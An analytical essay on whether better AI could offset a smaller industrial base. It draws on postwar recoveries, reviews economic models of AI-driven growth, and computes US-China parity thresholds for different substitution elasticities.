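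In June 1948 the Western Allies introduced a new currency, and the German economic administration lifted many price controls. Recorded industrial production rose by about half in the next six months. That was too little time to build that much new plant or train the engineers to run it, so most of the increase must have come from plant and people that were already there. How much of it was due to the reform is disputed. The economic historian Werner Abelshauser argued that the recovery had begun in 1947 as transport improved, and that the official figures exaggerated the jump because they missed goods that firms had been making and hiding. Either way, production recovered because existing capital came back into use. It passed its 1936 level around the end of 1949.

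East Germany is a rough check on the popular story. Its population was initially about as skilled as West Germany's, but the Soviet Union removed a much larger share of its industry as reparations, and it recovered more slowly. The loss of physical capital may have slowed the recovery, but central planning and the departure of many skilled people to the West could also explain it, so the comparison is weak evidence.

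Japan lost more than West Germany. In 1949 its government estimated that the war had destroyed about a third of the country's industrial machinery and four-fifths of its shipping. But Japan, too, had invested so much during the war that its physical wealth in 1945 was roughly what it had been in 1935. It had scrapped most of its cotton spindles for metal, though, and some of the remaining plant had been built to make weapons that nobody now wanted.

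Industrial production in 1946 was about 30 per cent of its level in the mid-1930s. With equal factor shares, losing a third of the machinery lowers output to about 80 per cent of its earlier level if σ is 0.5, and to 67 per cent if σ is zero. The loss of machinery alone therefore explains less than half of the fall, whatever the value of σ.

Coal was again a large part of the rest. During the war Japan had forced Korean and Chinese labourers to work in its mines, and when they left after the surrender, coal output fell to less than a fifth of its wartime level. The country also struggled to import raw materials, because most of its merchant fleet had been sunk and the occupation authorities controlled foreign trade. From 1947 the government directed scarce coal to the steelworks and the steel back to the mines. Rapid inflation lasted until a severe budget in 1949. In 1950 the Korean War brought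 large American orders, and industrial production passed its prewar level in about 1951.

Neither recovery identifies σ. The ratio of knowledge to usable physical capital did not rise as the popular story requires, and output fell and then rose mainly because fuel, transport and trade stopped and restarted. These interruptions changed how much of the existing plant could run, which appears in the accounts as a large shift in productivity. So many things went wrong together that it is hard even to isolate the effect of one input on output.

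Surviving skills surely helped. Mechanics were needed to repair locomotives and convert aircraft factories to other products, and a country without them would have taken far longer to recover. Skills probably mattered more in the two decades after 1950, when both economies grew much more than restarting idle plant could explain. By then, however, both were investing heavily in new factories and equipment, much of it based on American technology. Their engineers were valuable because they knew what to build and how to run it, which is a good argument for having both engineers and factories.

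## What values do models of AI-driven growth assume, and what supports them?

Cognitive work has never multiplied while the stock of machines stayed the same, so economists who model AI-driven growth cannot estimate σ, the elasticity of substitution between the two, directly from history. Some derive limits on it from physics, some borrow an estimate for other inputs, and some avoid the question by letting AI build more machines.

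### Physical action and instructions

Growiec, Jabłońska and Parteka (2024), in *Hardware and Software*, start from the observation that making anything takes physical action, which uses energy, and instructions for that action, which are information. They call these two inputs hardware and software, but use both words more broadly than usual:

Y = F(L + K, H + Ψ).

Hardware is manual labour (L) plus physical capital (K), which includes computers. Software is human cognitive work (H) plus digital software (Ψ), which includes AI. The model therefore groups a porter with a forklift, and an engineer with a scheduling program. This grouping suits a comparison between knowledge and factories much better than the usual split between labour and capital.

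Production requires both instructions and action, so Growiec and colleagues conclude that hardware and software are essential complements, with σ between zero and one. They leave the exact value open because it depends on how many ways there are to make the same thing.

This conclusion goes slightly further than the argument supports. In a Cobb-Douglas function, output is also zero when either input is missing, but σ is one and output has no ceiling. A ceiling requires the further assumption that a given set of machines can't produce an unlimited amount, however good the instructions are. That is surely true of a rolling mill, but it doesn't establish whether the limit is 20 per cent above present output or 20 times higher.

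Growiec and colleagues measured the inputs in the United States from 1968 to 2019. They scored about 1,000 occupations by how manual they are and combined the scores with hours worked. They counted structures as hardware and intellectual property as software. They divided equipment by who uses it, so the more manual a job is, the more of its equipment counts as hardware. They call this assumption tentative, and it oddly implies that digital software made up about 48 per cent of American capital in 2019. On these measures, hardware grew by 1.8 per cent a year and software by 3.5 per cent, which includes an assumed 1.5 per cent from technical progress.

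The model's σ of 0.83 was chosen rather than estimated. It was set together with six other parameters so that the model roughly matched average economic growth, labour's average share of income and the pay gap between cognitive and manual work. Values that made labour's share or the pay gap swing implausibly were rejected.

σ can hardly be inferred from average growth. Even a Cobb-Douglas function, with weights of 0.44 on hardware and 0.56 on software, gives growth of 0.44 × 1.8 + 0.56 × 3.5, or about 2.75 per cent a year, close to the actual 2.7. Changes in income shares are more informative. With a σ of 0.5, hardware's share would have risen from about 34 to 55 per cent over the period, compared with 42 to 46 per cent at 0.83. But a σ of 1.2 would have moved the shares just as little in the other direction, and Growiec and colleagues exclude it on theoretical rather than empirical grounds.

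If the elasticity is 0.83 and hardware stays fixed, ten times as much software would multiply output by 3.2, and a hundred times as much would multiply it by 7.8. No amount of software could multiply output by more than about 61. If the elasticity is 0.6, which they describe as the usual estimate for capital and labour, that limit is 3.4.

Those gains require both human and digital cognitive work to grow. For the past, Growiec and colleagues set σ between human cognitive work and digital software at 0.36. With that value, unlimited digital software would raise output by only about 12 per cent if the number of human thinkers and machines stayed the same. They expect this second elasticity to rise above one when AI can do every essential cognitive task. Output would then grow as fast as the stock of computing hardware, perhaps 20 to 30 per cent a year. Their model allows such fast growth even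 though the first elasticity is below one, because hardware can grow too.

### When intelligence saturates

In *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, Kording and Marinescu (2025) divide the economy into an intelligence sector, where people could work remotely, and a physical sector, where they must be on site. In their model, total output is a CES function of the two sectors' output. Each sector has its own capital, and workers can move freely between them. AI replaces workers easily in the intelligence sector, but machines replace them much less easily in the physical sector.

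Kording and Marinescu take σ between the sectors from Oberfield and Raval's estimate for capital and labour in American manufacturing, an elasticity that economists usually put at about 0.6 to 0.7. If the sectors have equal weights, unlimited intelligence could then multiply output by at most 2.8 to 5 while physical production stays fixed. They call this levelling-off intelligence saturation.

The elasticity borrowed from Oberfield and Raval is only an analogy, because many of the workers in their data do manual jobs. Kording and Marinescu's physical sector also includes surgery, courtroom advocacy and classroom teaching, so a shortage there could be a shortage of surgeons rather than factories.

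They also offer more direct evidence that intelligence has diminishing returns. People with higher IQs are not proportionately more successful, and as the number of researchers has grown, their contributions to growth have become smaller. When schools closed during the pandemic, pupils did worse, although much of the teaching material was still available online. The school evidence is the most relevant because a physical input disappeared while much of the intelligence remained, but it doesn't show how much better the material would have had to be to make up for the loss. The IQ comparison covers only the narrow range of human ability, and the value of a person's work can differ greatly from their earnings.

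Marinescu told Penn Today that when the sectors are complements, wages and output eventually reach a strict plateau. Kording thought they were complements because "we kind of need actual stuff". Few people would dispute that we need some physical production, but that is compatible with a σ of either 0.5 or 0.9.

The plateau also rises if workers move into physical jobs. Kording and Marinescu note that 60 per cent of workers could work remotely at the height of the pandemic. If AI took over all their jobs and they moved to physical ones, the physical workforce would be two and a half times as large. If physical workers and their machines had equal shares and a σ of 0.5, and no machines were added, physical output and the ceiling on total output would both rise by 43 per cent.

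### Tasks and weak links

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) is a simulation of the world economy in which spending on chips and research gradually allows AI to do more tasks. Its production function is

Y = A·T^(1−α)·K^α.

T is a composite of all labour tasks, whether people or AI systems do them, and K is physical capital other than computing hardware. An optional third input, such as land, has no weight by default. The production function is Cobb-Douglas, so σ between T and K is one. Epoch sets α at 0.35, loosely based on capital's typical share of income. With half the physical capital, an economy would need only about 1.45 times as much T to keep output the same.

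Epoch gives no estimate to support a σ of one between T and K. It cites a 2019 study by Knoblach and others, which found long-run elasticities of 0.45 to 0.87 between capital and labour in the economy as a whole. But *GATE* applies that range to substitution between tasks, and sets that σ at about 0.6. If Epoch had applied the range to capital and labour instead, physical capital would cap how much AI could raise output in the model, even after AI had automated every task.

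In *GATE*, the tasks that AI can't yet do limit how much output can grow. Suppose AI supplies unlimited labour for half of all tasks, and the stock of physical capital stays the same. Output then doubles if the displaced workers stop working, and roughly triples if they all move to the remaining tasks. When AI can do 90 per cent of tasks, the multiples are 10 and 45, and when it can do every task, there is no limit.

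Economists, including Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti in their 2026 work on automation, use the term "weak links" for tasks that hold everything else back. For example, if a shipyard is waiting for welders, a better design office doesn't get the ship finished sooner. A preliminary draft by Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026), which shares the title *Is Software Eating the World?* with Aum and Shin's study, draws on Jones and Tonetti's work to explain why AI could become much cheaper and spread widely while adding little to output.

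A weak link can be a non-physical step, such as a manager's signature or a safety inspection, that more factories would not remove. *GATE* can't separate such steps from physical weak links because it does not distinguish manual tasks from cognitive ones, a simplification that Epoch acknowledges. The model also holds general productivity constant, so AI can't raise it by redesigning machines.

### Factories that build factories

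*The industrial explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025) allows physical capital to grow, and describes three stages. In the first, AI systems direct human workers, and physical output rises tenfold within a few years. In the second, robots replace those workers in factories that make more robots and factories. Davidson and Hadshar argue that with today's physical technology and full automation of cognitive work, these robots and factories could copy themselves about once a year. In the third, nanotechnology lets tiny machines assemble almost any structure that physics allows.

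The tenfold gain is a judgement. If the machines stayed the same and the two inputs had equal shares, even unlimited cognition could multiply output by ten only if σ were at least 0.77. If σ were lower, AI would have to make each machine far more productive or add new ones. American aircraft plants in the Second World War got 35 to 40 per cent more aircraft from the same labour and floor space. AI might find improvements that their human managers missed, but a tenfold gain within a few years would still be an enormous jump for an industry that already runs its plant well.

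Epoch's figures allow a rough check on the second stage. The world has about $450 trillion of physical capital and produces about $105 trillion a year. Epoch assumes that 6.5 per cent of capital wears out each year and that building faster costs more, so that adding as much capital in a year as already exists costs 50 per cent extra. On those assumptions, the capital stock would take about five years to double even if output grew at the same rate and all of it were invested. Doubling the stock in one year would cost about $675 trillion, more than six times the world's present annual output, before counting the cost of replacing what wears out.

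If output had first risen tenfold, the same investment would take about two-thirds of output, which is extremely high but conceivable. A doubling time of one year is therefore much more plausible after the first stage than before it. Robot factories could also double faster than capital as a whole, because they don't require doubling the world's houses and roads. But they would need mines, power stations and chip plants, and the slowest of these to expand could limit how fast the factories double.

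*The AI Industrial Explosion*, a separate series of posts, addresses this problem with government input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others. The tables can be used to calculate how fast the whole supply chain can reproduce itself once labour is automated. Suppose, with invented numbers, that £100 of robot factories can make £50 of new robot factories a year, while £10 wears out. The stock grows by 40 per cent a year and doubles in about two years. If every £100 of robot factories also needs £100 of mines and power stations, the same £50 of output is added to £200 of capital, of which £20 wears out each year. Growth falls to 15 per cent a year, and doubling takes about five years.

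If these doubling times are right, the initial size of a country's industrial base affects when it can reach a given level of output more than how much it can eventually produce. Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?* raises the possibility that a country could develop human-level AI after a rival and still become industrially dominant, if it were better placed to multiply its factories.

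### What each value rests on

| Model | Pair compared | σ | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growiec and colleagues | Hardware (machines + manual labour) and software (human + digital cognition) | 0.83 | Judgement, roughly fitted to US averages, with values above one excluded by theory |
| Growiec and colleagues | Human cognitive work and digital software | 0.36 | Judgement, roughly fitted to US averages |
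| Kording and Marinescu | Output of the intelligence and physical sectors | About 0.6 to 0.7 | Analogy with capital and labour in manufacturing |
| *GATE* | All labour tasks (human + AI) and physical capital | 1 | Judgement, from the choice of Cobb-Douglas |
| *GATE* | One task and another | About 0.6 | Analogy with capital and labour |
| Jones and Tonetti | One task and another | Below 1 | The assumption that makes a task a weak link |
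| Davidson and Hadshar | AI direction and physical production | None given; at least 0.77 if machines stay the same and shares are equal | Judgement about a tenfold gain |

None of these values is an estimate of σ between AI cognition and physical capital. Only two are based on actual estimates, and both of those were for σ between capital and all labour.

The argument that returns to cognition fall rapidly is strongest when the machines are fixed. Kording and Marinescu point out that a smarter controller can raise a car plant's throughput and reduce scrap, but mechanical limits, safety and the need to keep every station on the line in step restrict the gain. Growiec and colleagues add that machines and vehicles became much faster over two centuries of industrial growth, but that most of the possible gains in speed have now been made. Computers are an exception because the energy they need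 for a calculation has halved about every 18 months for 60 years, though they too must eventually reach a physical limit.

The opposing argument is that a limit on today's machines need not apply to future ones. AI could redesign the car to need fewer welds, design a press that does the work of two, or plan the construction of the next plant. Part of the dispute is about definitions. Growiec and colleagues count a machine that carries twice the load on the same fuel as more capital, even if only its design has improved. Someone who counts machines would say that knowledge had replaced physical capital.

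The two sides also hold different things constant. Kording and Marinescu's ceiling applies while physical production is fixed. If physical production grows by 3 per cent a year, the ceiling rises by 9 per cent in three years, but if production doubles every year, the ceiling is eight times as high after three years. One can therefore accept Kording and Marinescu's elasticity and still expect the growth that Davidson and Hadshar describe.

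The pessimistic view seems safer for the first year or two, because little new plant could be running by then. Epoch cites a study of 635 chip plants that took an average of 1.6 to 2.2 years to build, depending on the region. By the fifth year, the answer depends mostly on how fast capital can multiply and how much AI improves it, and there is little evidence on either. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) weighed nine objections, including regulation and production bottlenecks, and reached a similar position. It found explosive growth plausible if AI can broadly replace human labour, but considered high confidence unwarranted and listed physical bottlenecks among the main open questions.

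### Two signs to watch

Bontadini and colleagues propose tracking the share of income that goes to AI capital, and its rental price. By AI capital they mean a bundle of software, data and computing power. For AI capital and labour, with w as the wage and r as the rental price of AI capital, a CES function implies

log(AI capital's share / labour's share) = constant + (σ−1)·log(w/r).

Suppose the rental price of AI capital falls by half relative to wages, and its income rises from 5 to 7 per cent of labour income. If nothing else has changed, σ is about 1.5. This elasticity is between AI and workers, so it isn't direct evidence of whether AI replaces factories. The second sign, a falling rental price, would indicate that AI developers are becoming more productive and that other firms have a growing reason to adopt AI.

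AI capital's share and its rental price are both hard to measure. When a manufacturer rents AI through the cloud, the accounts usually record the fee as an operating expense, so AI capital's share looks too low in manufacturing and the software industry's profits look too high. Price indexes also miss improvements in quality. If a subscription becomes 10 per cent cheaper while the AI behind it becomes twice as capable, the true price has fallen by 55 per cent. In the example above, if the rental price had really fallen by three-quarters instead of half, σ would be about 1.2. And because a few developers make most of the investment, national figures may largely describe those firms.

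Firms have to reorganise their work before they get much out of AI, so early changes in income shares understate the long-run response. Bontadini and colleagues built a trial price index for AI services, which has fallen, suggesting that AI will spread widely in the coming years. Their estimates of how firms substitute between inputs are less encouraging. They are consistent with an economy where firms have invested too little in reorganisation and weak links still hold back output.

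## Which values would let better AI offset a smaller industrial base within a few years?

Suppose one country, the leader, has better AI, and its rival has more factories. Both have the same CES function, with elasticity σ and weight a on knowledge inputs. The leader has A units of all knowledge inputs combined ("cognition" for short) and one unit of physical capital. The rival has one unit of cognition and m units of physical capital. If A = 10, AI has added nine times as much useful thinking as the leader's people and software provided before.

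The two countries produce the same amount when

a·A^ρ + (1−a) = a + (1−a)·m^ρ.

Subtracting (1−a) from both sides and dividing by a gives the cognition the leader needs:

A^ρ = 1 − ((1−a)/a)·(1 − m^ρ).

At σ = 1, where ρ is zero, the answer is A = m^((1−a)/a) instead.

When σ is below one, A^ρ shrinks towards zero as A grows but never reaches it, so the equation has a solution only if the right-hand side is positive. If a is below one half, the right-hand side stops being positive once m^ρ falls to (1−2a)/(1−a). At or below that value, no amount of cognition is enough, because the leader's output has a ceiling.

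Velic's income shares suggest two values for a. Skilled labour and intangible capital earn about 45 per cent of what they and tangible capital earn together, so a = 0.45 if we leave out unskilled labour. Factories also need manual workers, and counting unskilled labour on the physical side lowers a to 0.28. In that case, m stands for the factories and their manual workers together. The table gives the σ that the leader has to exceed.

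| Rival's capital (m) | Lowest workable σ, a = 0.45 | Lowest workable σ, a = 0.28 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.29 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 0.39 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 0.57 | 0.82 |

A σ just above these values helps little, because the leader would still need an enormous amount of cognition. With a = 0.28 and m = 2, it needs about 10 times the rival's cognition to match the rival at σ = 0.75, and about 6 times at σ = 1. At σ = 0.5, roughly the average estimate for capital and labour after correction for publication bias, no amount of cognition is enough. The choice of a matters as much as the choice of σ. With a = 0.45, 2.6 times the rival's cognition would be enough even at σ = 0.5.

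The column for a = 0.45 looks encouraging partly for a bad reason. The rival in this formula has twice the factories but no more engineers to run them, so when σ is low its extra factories are nearly worthless. A country that really has twice the factories has usually hired people for them. If the rival has m times as much of both inputs, it produces m times as much, and the leader has to raise its own output m-fold with the capital it has. The condition becomes

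a·A^ρ + (1−a) = m^ρ,

which has a solution only if m^ρ is greater than 1−a. For m = 2, the lowest workable σ rises from 0.29 to 0.54 with a = 0.45, and from 0.58 to 0.68 with a = 0.28. This staffed version is also the right one for most real comparisons, since official statistics report what countries produce and rarely what machines they own.

### How large is the gap?

The United States and China are the obvious pair to try, with the United States as the AI leader. World Bank figures put manufacturing value added in 2024 at $4,661 billion for China (data page *China*) and $2,913 billion for the United States (Trading Economics, *United States*), so m is 1.6. The American standards institute NIST estimates that China had 30.2 per cent of the world total that year and the United States 15.2 per cent (Sci-Tech Today, *Manufacturing Statistics By Market Size And Trends (2026)*, 2026), which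 makes m 2.0. Lyu and Chen (2026) claim nearly 30 per cent for China in 2025 in *China's industrial progress opens doors for the world*, a commentary for the state news agency Xinhua.

Dollar figures are a poor measure of factories. China's value added peaked at $4,909 billion in 2021 and was lower in 2024, though the country surely didn't have fewer machines. Value added also counts a dollar of medicine and a dollar of steel plate as equal. Physical measures give a much larger gap. China made 960.8 million tonnes of crude steel in 2025 and the United States made 82.0 million, according to the industry association worldsteel (2026), so m is 11.7 by this measure.

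For shipbuilding, a lower limit on m is easier to give than the ratio itself. UNCTAD's *Maritime and other transport* (2026) reports that China, South Korea and Japan built 91 per cent of the tonnage completed in 2025, so American yards share the other 9 per cent with the rest of the world. China alone has made around half of all deliveries since 2023, according to the OECD. Its industry ministry claims 56 per cent for 2025, according to The Maritime Executive's *China Continued Shipbuilding Dominance in 2025, Raking in Most Orders* (2026). If China's share is half, m would be about 5.5 even if the United States built all of the other 9 per cent.

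| Measure | m, China against the United States | Lowest workable σ, a = 0.45 | Lowest workable σ, a = 0.28 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing value added, World Bank | 1.6 | 0.44 | 0.59 |
| Manufacturing value added, NIST | 2.0 | 0.54 | 0.68 |
| Ships | at least 5.5 | at least 0.74 | at least 0.84 |
| Crude steel | 11.7 | 0.80 | 0.88 |

These thresholds use the staffed version. For steel, the leader would need far more cognition even with σ above the threshold. At a σ of 1.1, the value for French firms, it would need 130 times its present cognition with a = 0.45 and over 1,000 times with a = 0.28.

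A reliable alliance helps the leader more than any plausible change in σ. According to IBTimes UK's *China Tightens Its Grip on Global Manufacturing*, World Bank data give China 28 per cent of global manufacturing, the United States 17, the euro area 15 and Japan 5. The last three together exceed China's share, so m is below one and there is no gap for AI to fill. In steel, adding the European Union, Japan and South Korea to the United States lowers m from 11.7 to 2.7. In ships, adding South Korea and Japan lowers it to between 1.2 and 1.6, though the sources measure tonnage differently.

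### When the rival has AI too

So far the rival's AI has stood still. If its cognition is c instead of 1, the formula for parity becomes

A^ρ = c^ρ − ((1−a)/a)·(1 − m^ρ).

With a = 0.45, σ = 0.5 and m = 2, a leader with a hundred times the rival's cognition produces 1.80 while the rival produces 1.38. But if the rival's cognition rises to 10, a tenth of the leader's, the rival produces 3.13. Once the rival's cognition (c) passes 1.64, the leader could not match its output even with unlimited cognition. This is because the rival has idle capacity that more cognition would put to use, while the leader already uses most of its own.

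The next table shows how many times the rival's cognition the leader needs, still with a = 0.45 and m = 2.

| σ | Rival's cognition 1 | Rival's cognition 10 | Rival's cognition 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.6 | no amount | no amount |
| 0.75 | 2.4 | 10.5 | no amount |
| 1 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| 1.25 | 2.3 | 1.7 | 1.4 |

At the start, σ hardly matters. As AI improves in both countries, a fixed lead becomes less valuable if σ is below one and more valuable if σ is above one. Both countries' cognition may grow a great deal, so it matters whether σ is above or below one.

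The best measurements of how large an AI lead is realistic come from computer security. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which tested two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. Both have open weights, so anyone can download and run them. They did about as well as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier, whereas open models released from January to September 2025 had trailed by six to ten months.

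In February 2026 the institute estimated that the length of cyber tasks leading models could complete with 80 per cent reliability doubled every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. At that rate, a lag of four to seven months corresponds to a ratio of 1.8 to 2.8 in task length, a range that includes the 2.3 in the row for σ = 1.

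These figures are only a rough guide to how much AI cognition a country has. A model that can handle tasks twice as long doesn't supply twice as much cognition to a factory. AISI warns against using its results to judge other capabilities or to predict whether open models will repeat the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. It also tested two models anyone can download, so a Chinese developer with a better closed model would be closer to the frontier than those two are. A country's AI cognition also depends on how many copies of a model it can run. A country with five times the chips can run about five times as many copies, so a leader with only slightly better models but far more chips might still have a large A relative to c.

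The lag between the two economies still helps show how long an advantage lasts. Suppose, for illustration, that cognition grows tenfold a year in the leader's economy and that the rival follows the same path some months later. With a = 0.45, σ = 0.5 and m = 2, a leader with a seven-month lead overtakes the rival in about the fifth month and loses its advantage in about the eighth. With a four-month lead, it never overtakes. Even a σ of 0.5 is generous over a few months, since factories cut off from Japanese parts in 2011 showed almost no flexibility over half a year. If σ were one, a lead of about four and a half months would be enough for the leader to overtake the rival and stay ahead. With a = 0.28, it would need a lead of about nine months even at σ = 1.

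### One, three and five years

A calculation for a longer contest has to let σ rise over time and let both countries build. The path of σ must be interpolated, and two paths seem worth trying.

The cautious path uses 0.2 after one year, 0.4 after three and 0.75 after five. The first value is at the upper end of the range for the Japanese subsidiaries in 2011. The other two are close to the ends of the range in *Measuring Energy-saving Technological Change* (2020), which put σ between capital and labour at 0.41 to 0.75. That is a different pair of inputs, and the study doesn't tie either end of the range to a time horizon. The optimistic path uses 0.5, 0.8 and 1.1 so that it reaches the French firms' value at five years.

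The rival starts with 1.6 times as much of both inputs, and both grow by 6 per cent a year. China's statistics office reported that the value added of larger manufacturers grew by 6.4 per cent in 2025, according to WAM's *China's industrial output up 5.9 pct in 2025* (2026), so 6 per cent is roughly right if capital grows as fast as output. The leader's capital grows by an assumed 3 per cent a year. The rival's AI doesn't improve, which favours the leader. The table gives the leader's cognition as a multiple of its starting level.

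| Window | Cautious σ | A, with a = 0.45 | A, with a = 0.28 | Optimistic σ | A, with a = 0.45 | A, with a = 0.28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.2 | no amount | no amount | 0.5 | 8 | no amount |
| 3 years | 0.4 | no amount | no amount | 0.8 | 4 | 13 |
| 5 years | 0.75 | 6 | 30 | 1.1 | 4 | 9 |

In the first year, better AI could offset a smaller industrial base only under the most favourable combination of values in the table. By the fifth year it could do so under every combination, but it would have to multiply cognition by 4 to 30 times, depending on the values. In the putty-clay model, where only new plant is flexible and σ reaches just 0.17 after five years, no amount of AI would be enough under any of the combinations.

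The five-year figures for the cautious path are very sensitive to assumptions about the rival. If the rival starts with twice the base instead of 1.6 times, they rise from 6 to 12 and from 30 to more than 500. If the rival doubles its own cognition over the five years, they rise to 16 and about 230. With a = 0.28, the leader is so close to its ceiling that small changes in the assumptions change the results greatly, so the figure of 30 is not a forecast.

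The growth rates could turn out differently too. ITIF's *New Study Finds US Share of Global Manufacturing Fall to 11 Percent* (2025) reports a projection by UNIDO, the UN's industrial agency, that the American share will fall to 11 per cent by 2030. Even if China's share stayed at 30 per cent, m would then be 2.7. Baldwin, in *Is China Still the World’s Sole Manufacturing Superpower After Covid?*, is less pessimistic about the United States, noting that China's world share has grown more slowly since 2015 and that American manufacturing has picked up slightly since the pandemic, although he isn't sure this will last. In 2025, American steel output rose by 3.1 per cent while China's fell by 4.4 per cent. If those rates continued, m for steel would still be about 8 after five years.

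### Building more instead of managing with less

The leader can also use its AI to build factories faster, which works even when AI cannot replace factories at all (σ = 0).

To close a 1.6-fold gap by building alone, while the rival's capital grows by 6 per cent a year, the leader's capital would have to grow by 70 per cent in one year, by 24 per cent a year for three years, or by 16 per cent a year for five. Heavy industry could not meet the one-year figure, because plants take about two years to build. The five-year figure is extremely ambitious but not impossible. A whole economy growing at that rate would double its capital in about five years, which is roughly what *GATE*'s assumptions allow if a country consumed nothing. Manufacturing is only part of the economy, though, so its capital could grow faster than the total if a government diverted builders from houses to factories.

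A mixture of the two is much more plausible. On the cautious path, if the leader's capital grows by 10 per cent a year instead of 3, the cognition it needs after five years falls from 30 times to about 5 times with a = 0.28, and from 6 times to about 3 times with a = 0.45. At 15 per cent growth, it needs about 2.5 times in both cases, and much of that extra cognition goes into running the new plants. So if AI mainly speeds up construction, a modest gain in cognition could be enough by year five. In year one, though, no gain in cognition would be enough on the cautious path, even with 15 per cent capital growth.

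But the rival can build too, and it starts with more of the machines that make machines. New equipment that adds 15 per cent to the leader's stock would add only about 9 per cent to a stock 1.6 times as large. It is therefore easier for a country with a big industrial base to match each new factory than for the leader to build it.

People who expect very fast growth disagree with others on this question. In an online discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, one commenter argues that even a small nation could outgrow everyone else with a head start of years, and maybe of months, as long as nobody attacked it or imposed a very strong embargo. This is mathematically possible if robots can build robots fast enough. If the leader's capital doubled every year while the rival's still grew by 6 per cent, a 1.6-fold gap would close in about nine months and the steel gap in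 just under four years. The commenter accepts that the effect of an embargo depends on how much manufacturing and raw material a country needs to start such an economy. That seems the right concern, because a head start of a few months is little use if the first robot factories take two years to build.

### Tenfold changes from small ones

All these calculations assume a constant σ, and Velic's data give that assumption little support. His averages imply that skilled labour and intangible capital each grew only 1 to 2 per cent a year faster than tangible capital, and that their combination grew by about 40 per cent relative to it over 20 years. His σ of 1.27 comes largely from changes of that size, whereas some of the tables above multiply cognition by 10 or 100.

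Suppose σ is 1.27 until cognition per unit of capital has doubled, and 0.5 after that, because engineers have by then found the easy ways to manage with fewer machines. Data on smaller changes could not distinguish this from a constant 1.27. With a = 0.45 and capital fixed, a hundredfold rise in cognition multiplies output by about 14 if σ is constant and by 2.6 if it drops. With a constant σ, the leader could match a rival that produced 11.7 times as much, which is the steel ratio, but if σ drops, it could not match a rival that produced three times as much, however much cognition it added.

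The error could also go the other way, because AI might find methods suited to a hundred engineers per machine. Nobody has searched for such methods, since no firm has ever had that many engineers. But the pessimistic case seems more likely for machines that already run near a physical limit. Results that depend on two or three times the present amount of cognition deserve some trust, while those that depend on 30 or 500 times as much only reflect the choice of formula.

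### Steel, ships and everything else

A model with a single aggregate good counts software and ships as the same output, but a country can't replace lost ships with software. The comparison also varies by product, since China's lead over America is 1.6 to 1 in manufacturing as a whole and 11.7 to 1 in steel. Estimating how well a navy could replace its losses requires the ratio for shipyards and probably a lower value of a, because cranes, docks and welders account for so much of the work.

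Trade, however, reduces the need for AI to offset a smaller industrial base, because a country short of steel can import it while trade is open. The United States, Mexico and Canada used 144 million tonnes of steel in 2025, according to OECD's *Steel market and industry prospects*, and made about 107 million tonnes of crude steel, so imports supplied around a quarter. China made about 130 million tonnes more than it used. Crude and finished steel aren't quite the same, so these gaps are approximate, but North America is clearly a net importer and China a net exporter. The world also has far more steelmaking capacity than it needs. The OECD (2026) expects the excess to reach 745 million tonnes by 2028, nine times what the United States now makes, and reports record Chinese exports.

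If imports supply a quarter of a country's steel, a stockpile equal to six months' total use would cover the loss of all those imports for two years. The lowest values of σ in the table apply to shorter periods than that, so the stockpile would last until substitution became easier. In a conflict, however, a rival with many idle mills could expand production without building anything, and output figures leave out that excess capacity.

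Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) extends the argument about trade. Because cognition is worth most where there are workers and machines to direct, it expects American AI systems to guide workers in, for example, German factories, and most manufacturing after the arrival of human-level AI to happen outside the United States. In the parity formula, the leader would then be using other countries' capital as well as its own, so the relevant ratio would move towards that of the whole alliance. Forethought calls the essay speculative, but this part requires only that firms sell a useful service abroad. However, Forethought notes that a rival can train its own models on the answers of a system that is open to customers. This would raise c, the number whose increase would hurt the leader most.

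### Better machines, and firms that use AI

Assuming that AI adds cognition but does not make each machine more productive understates the leader's chances more than any other assumption. Suppose that AI also raises output per machine by 40 per cent, about what American aircraft plants achieved in the Second World War. Without this gain, no amount of cognition was enough in the three-year window on the cautious path. With it, three times the cognition is enough if a = 0.45. If a = 0.28, the leader still narrowly fails, but it would succeed with a gain of 50 per cent and about four times the cognition.

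If the rival's machines also improve by 40 per cent, the leader needs about 17 times the cognition with a = 0.45 and can't succeed with a = 0.28. TRAILS's *AI-Enabled Manufacturing Will Change How, When and Where Goods Are Made* reports that both governments expect AI to reduce downtime and raise production capacity. It also describes China as the largest user of industrial robots, with 295,000 units. Software can probably improve a plant full of robots more easily than one full of older manual machines, so the rival might gain more from the same AI.

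Either way, A measures the cognition that factories use, so a laboratory's best model doesn't raise A until factories adopt it. Sci-Tech Today puts AI adoption in American manufacturing at 22.4 per cent in November 2026, up from 12.7 per cent a year earlier. If adopting firms had 22.4 per cent of the machines and AI raised their output per machine by 40 per cent, the gain for the whole sector would be 9 per cent, which is too small to change the three-year result.

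History suggests that adoption can matter more than invention. Stanford HAI's *What Previous Industrial Revolutions Can Reveal* says that Britain, France and Germany were more scientifically sophisticated than the United States when machine tools spread, but American manufacturing rose by using the tools across many industries. It attributes this partly to a large American effort to train mechanical engineers. Britain lacked such engineers, and Germany kept them too far from its factories. China could play the American role this time by making better use of other countries' inventions.
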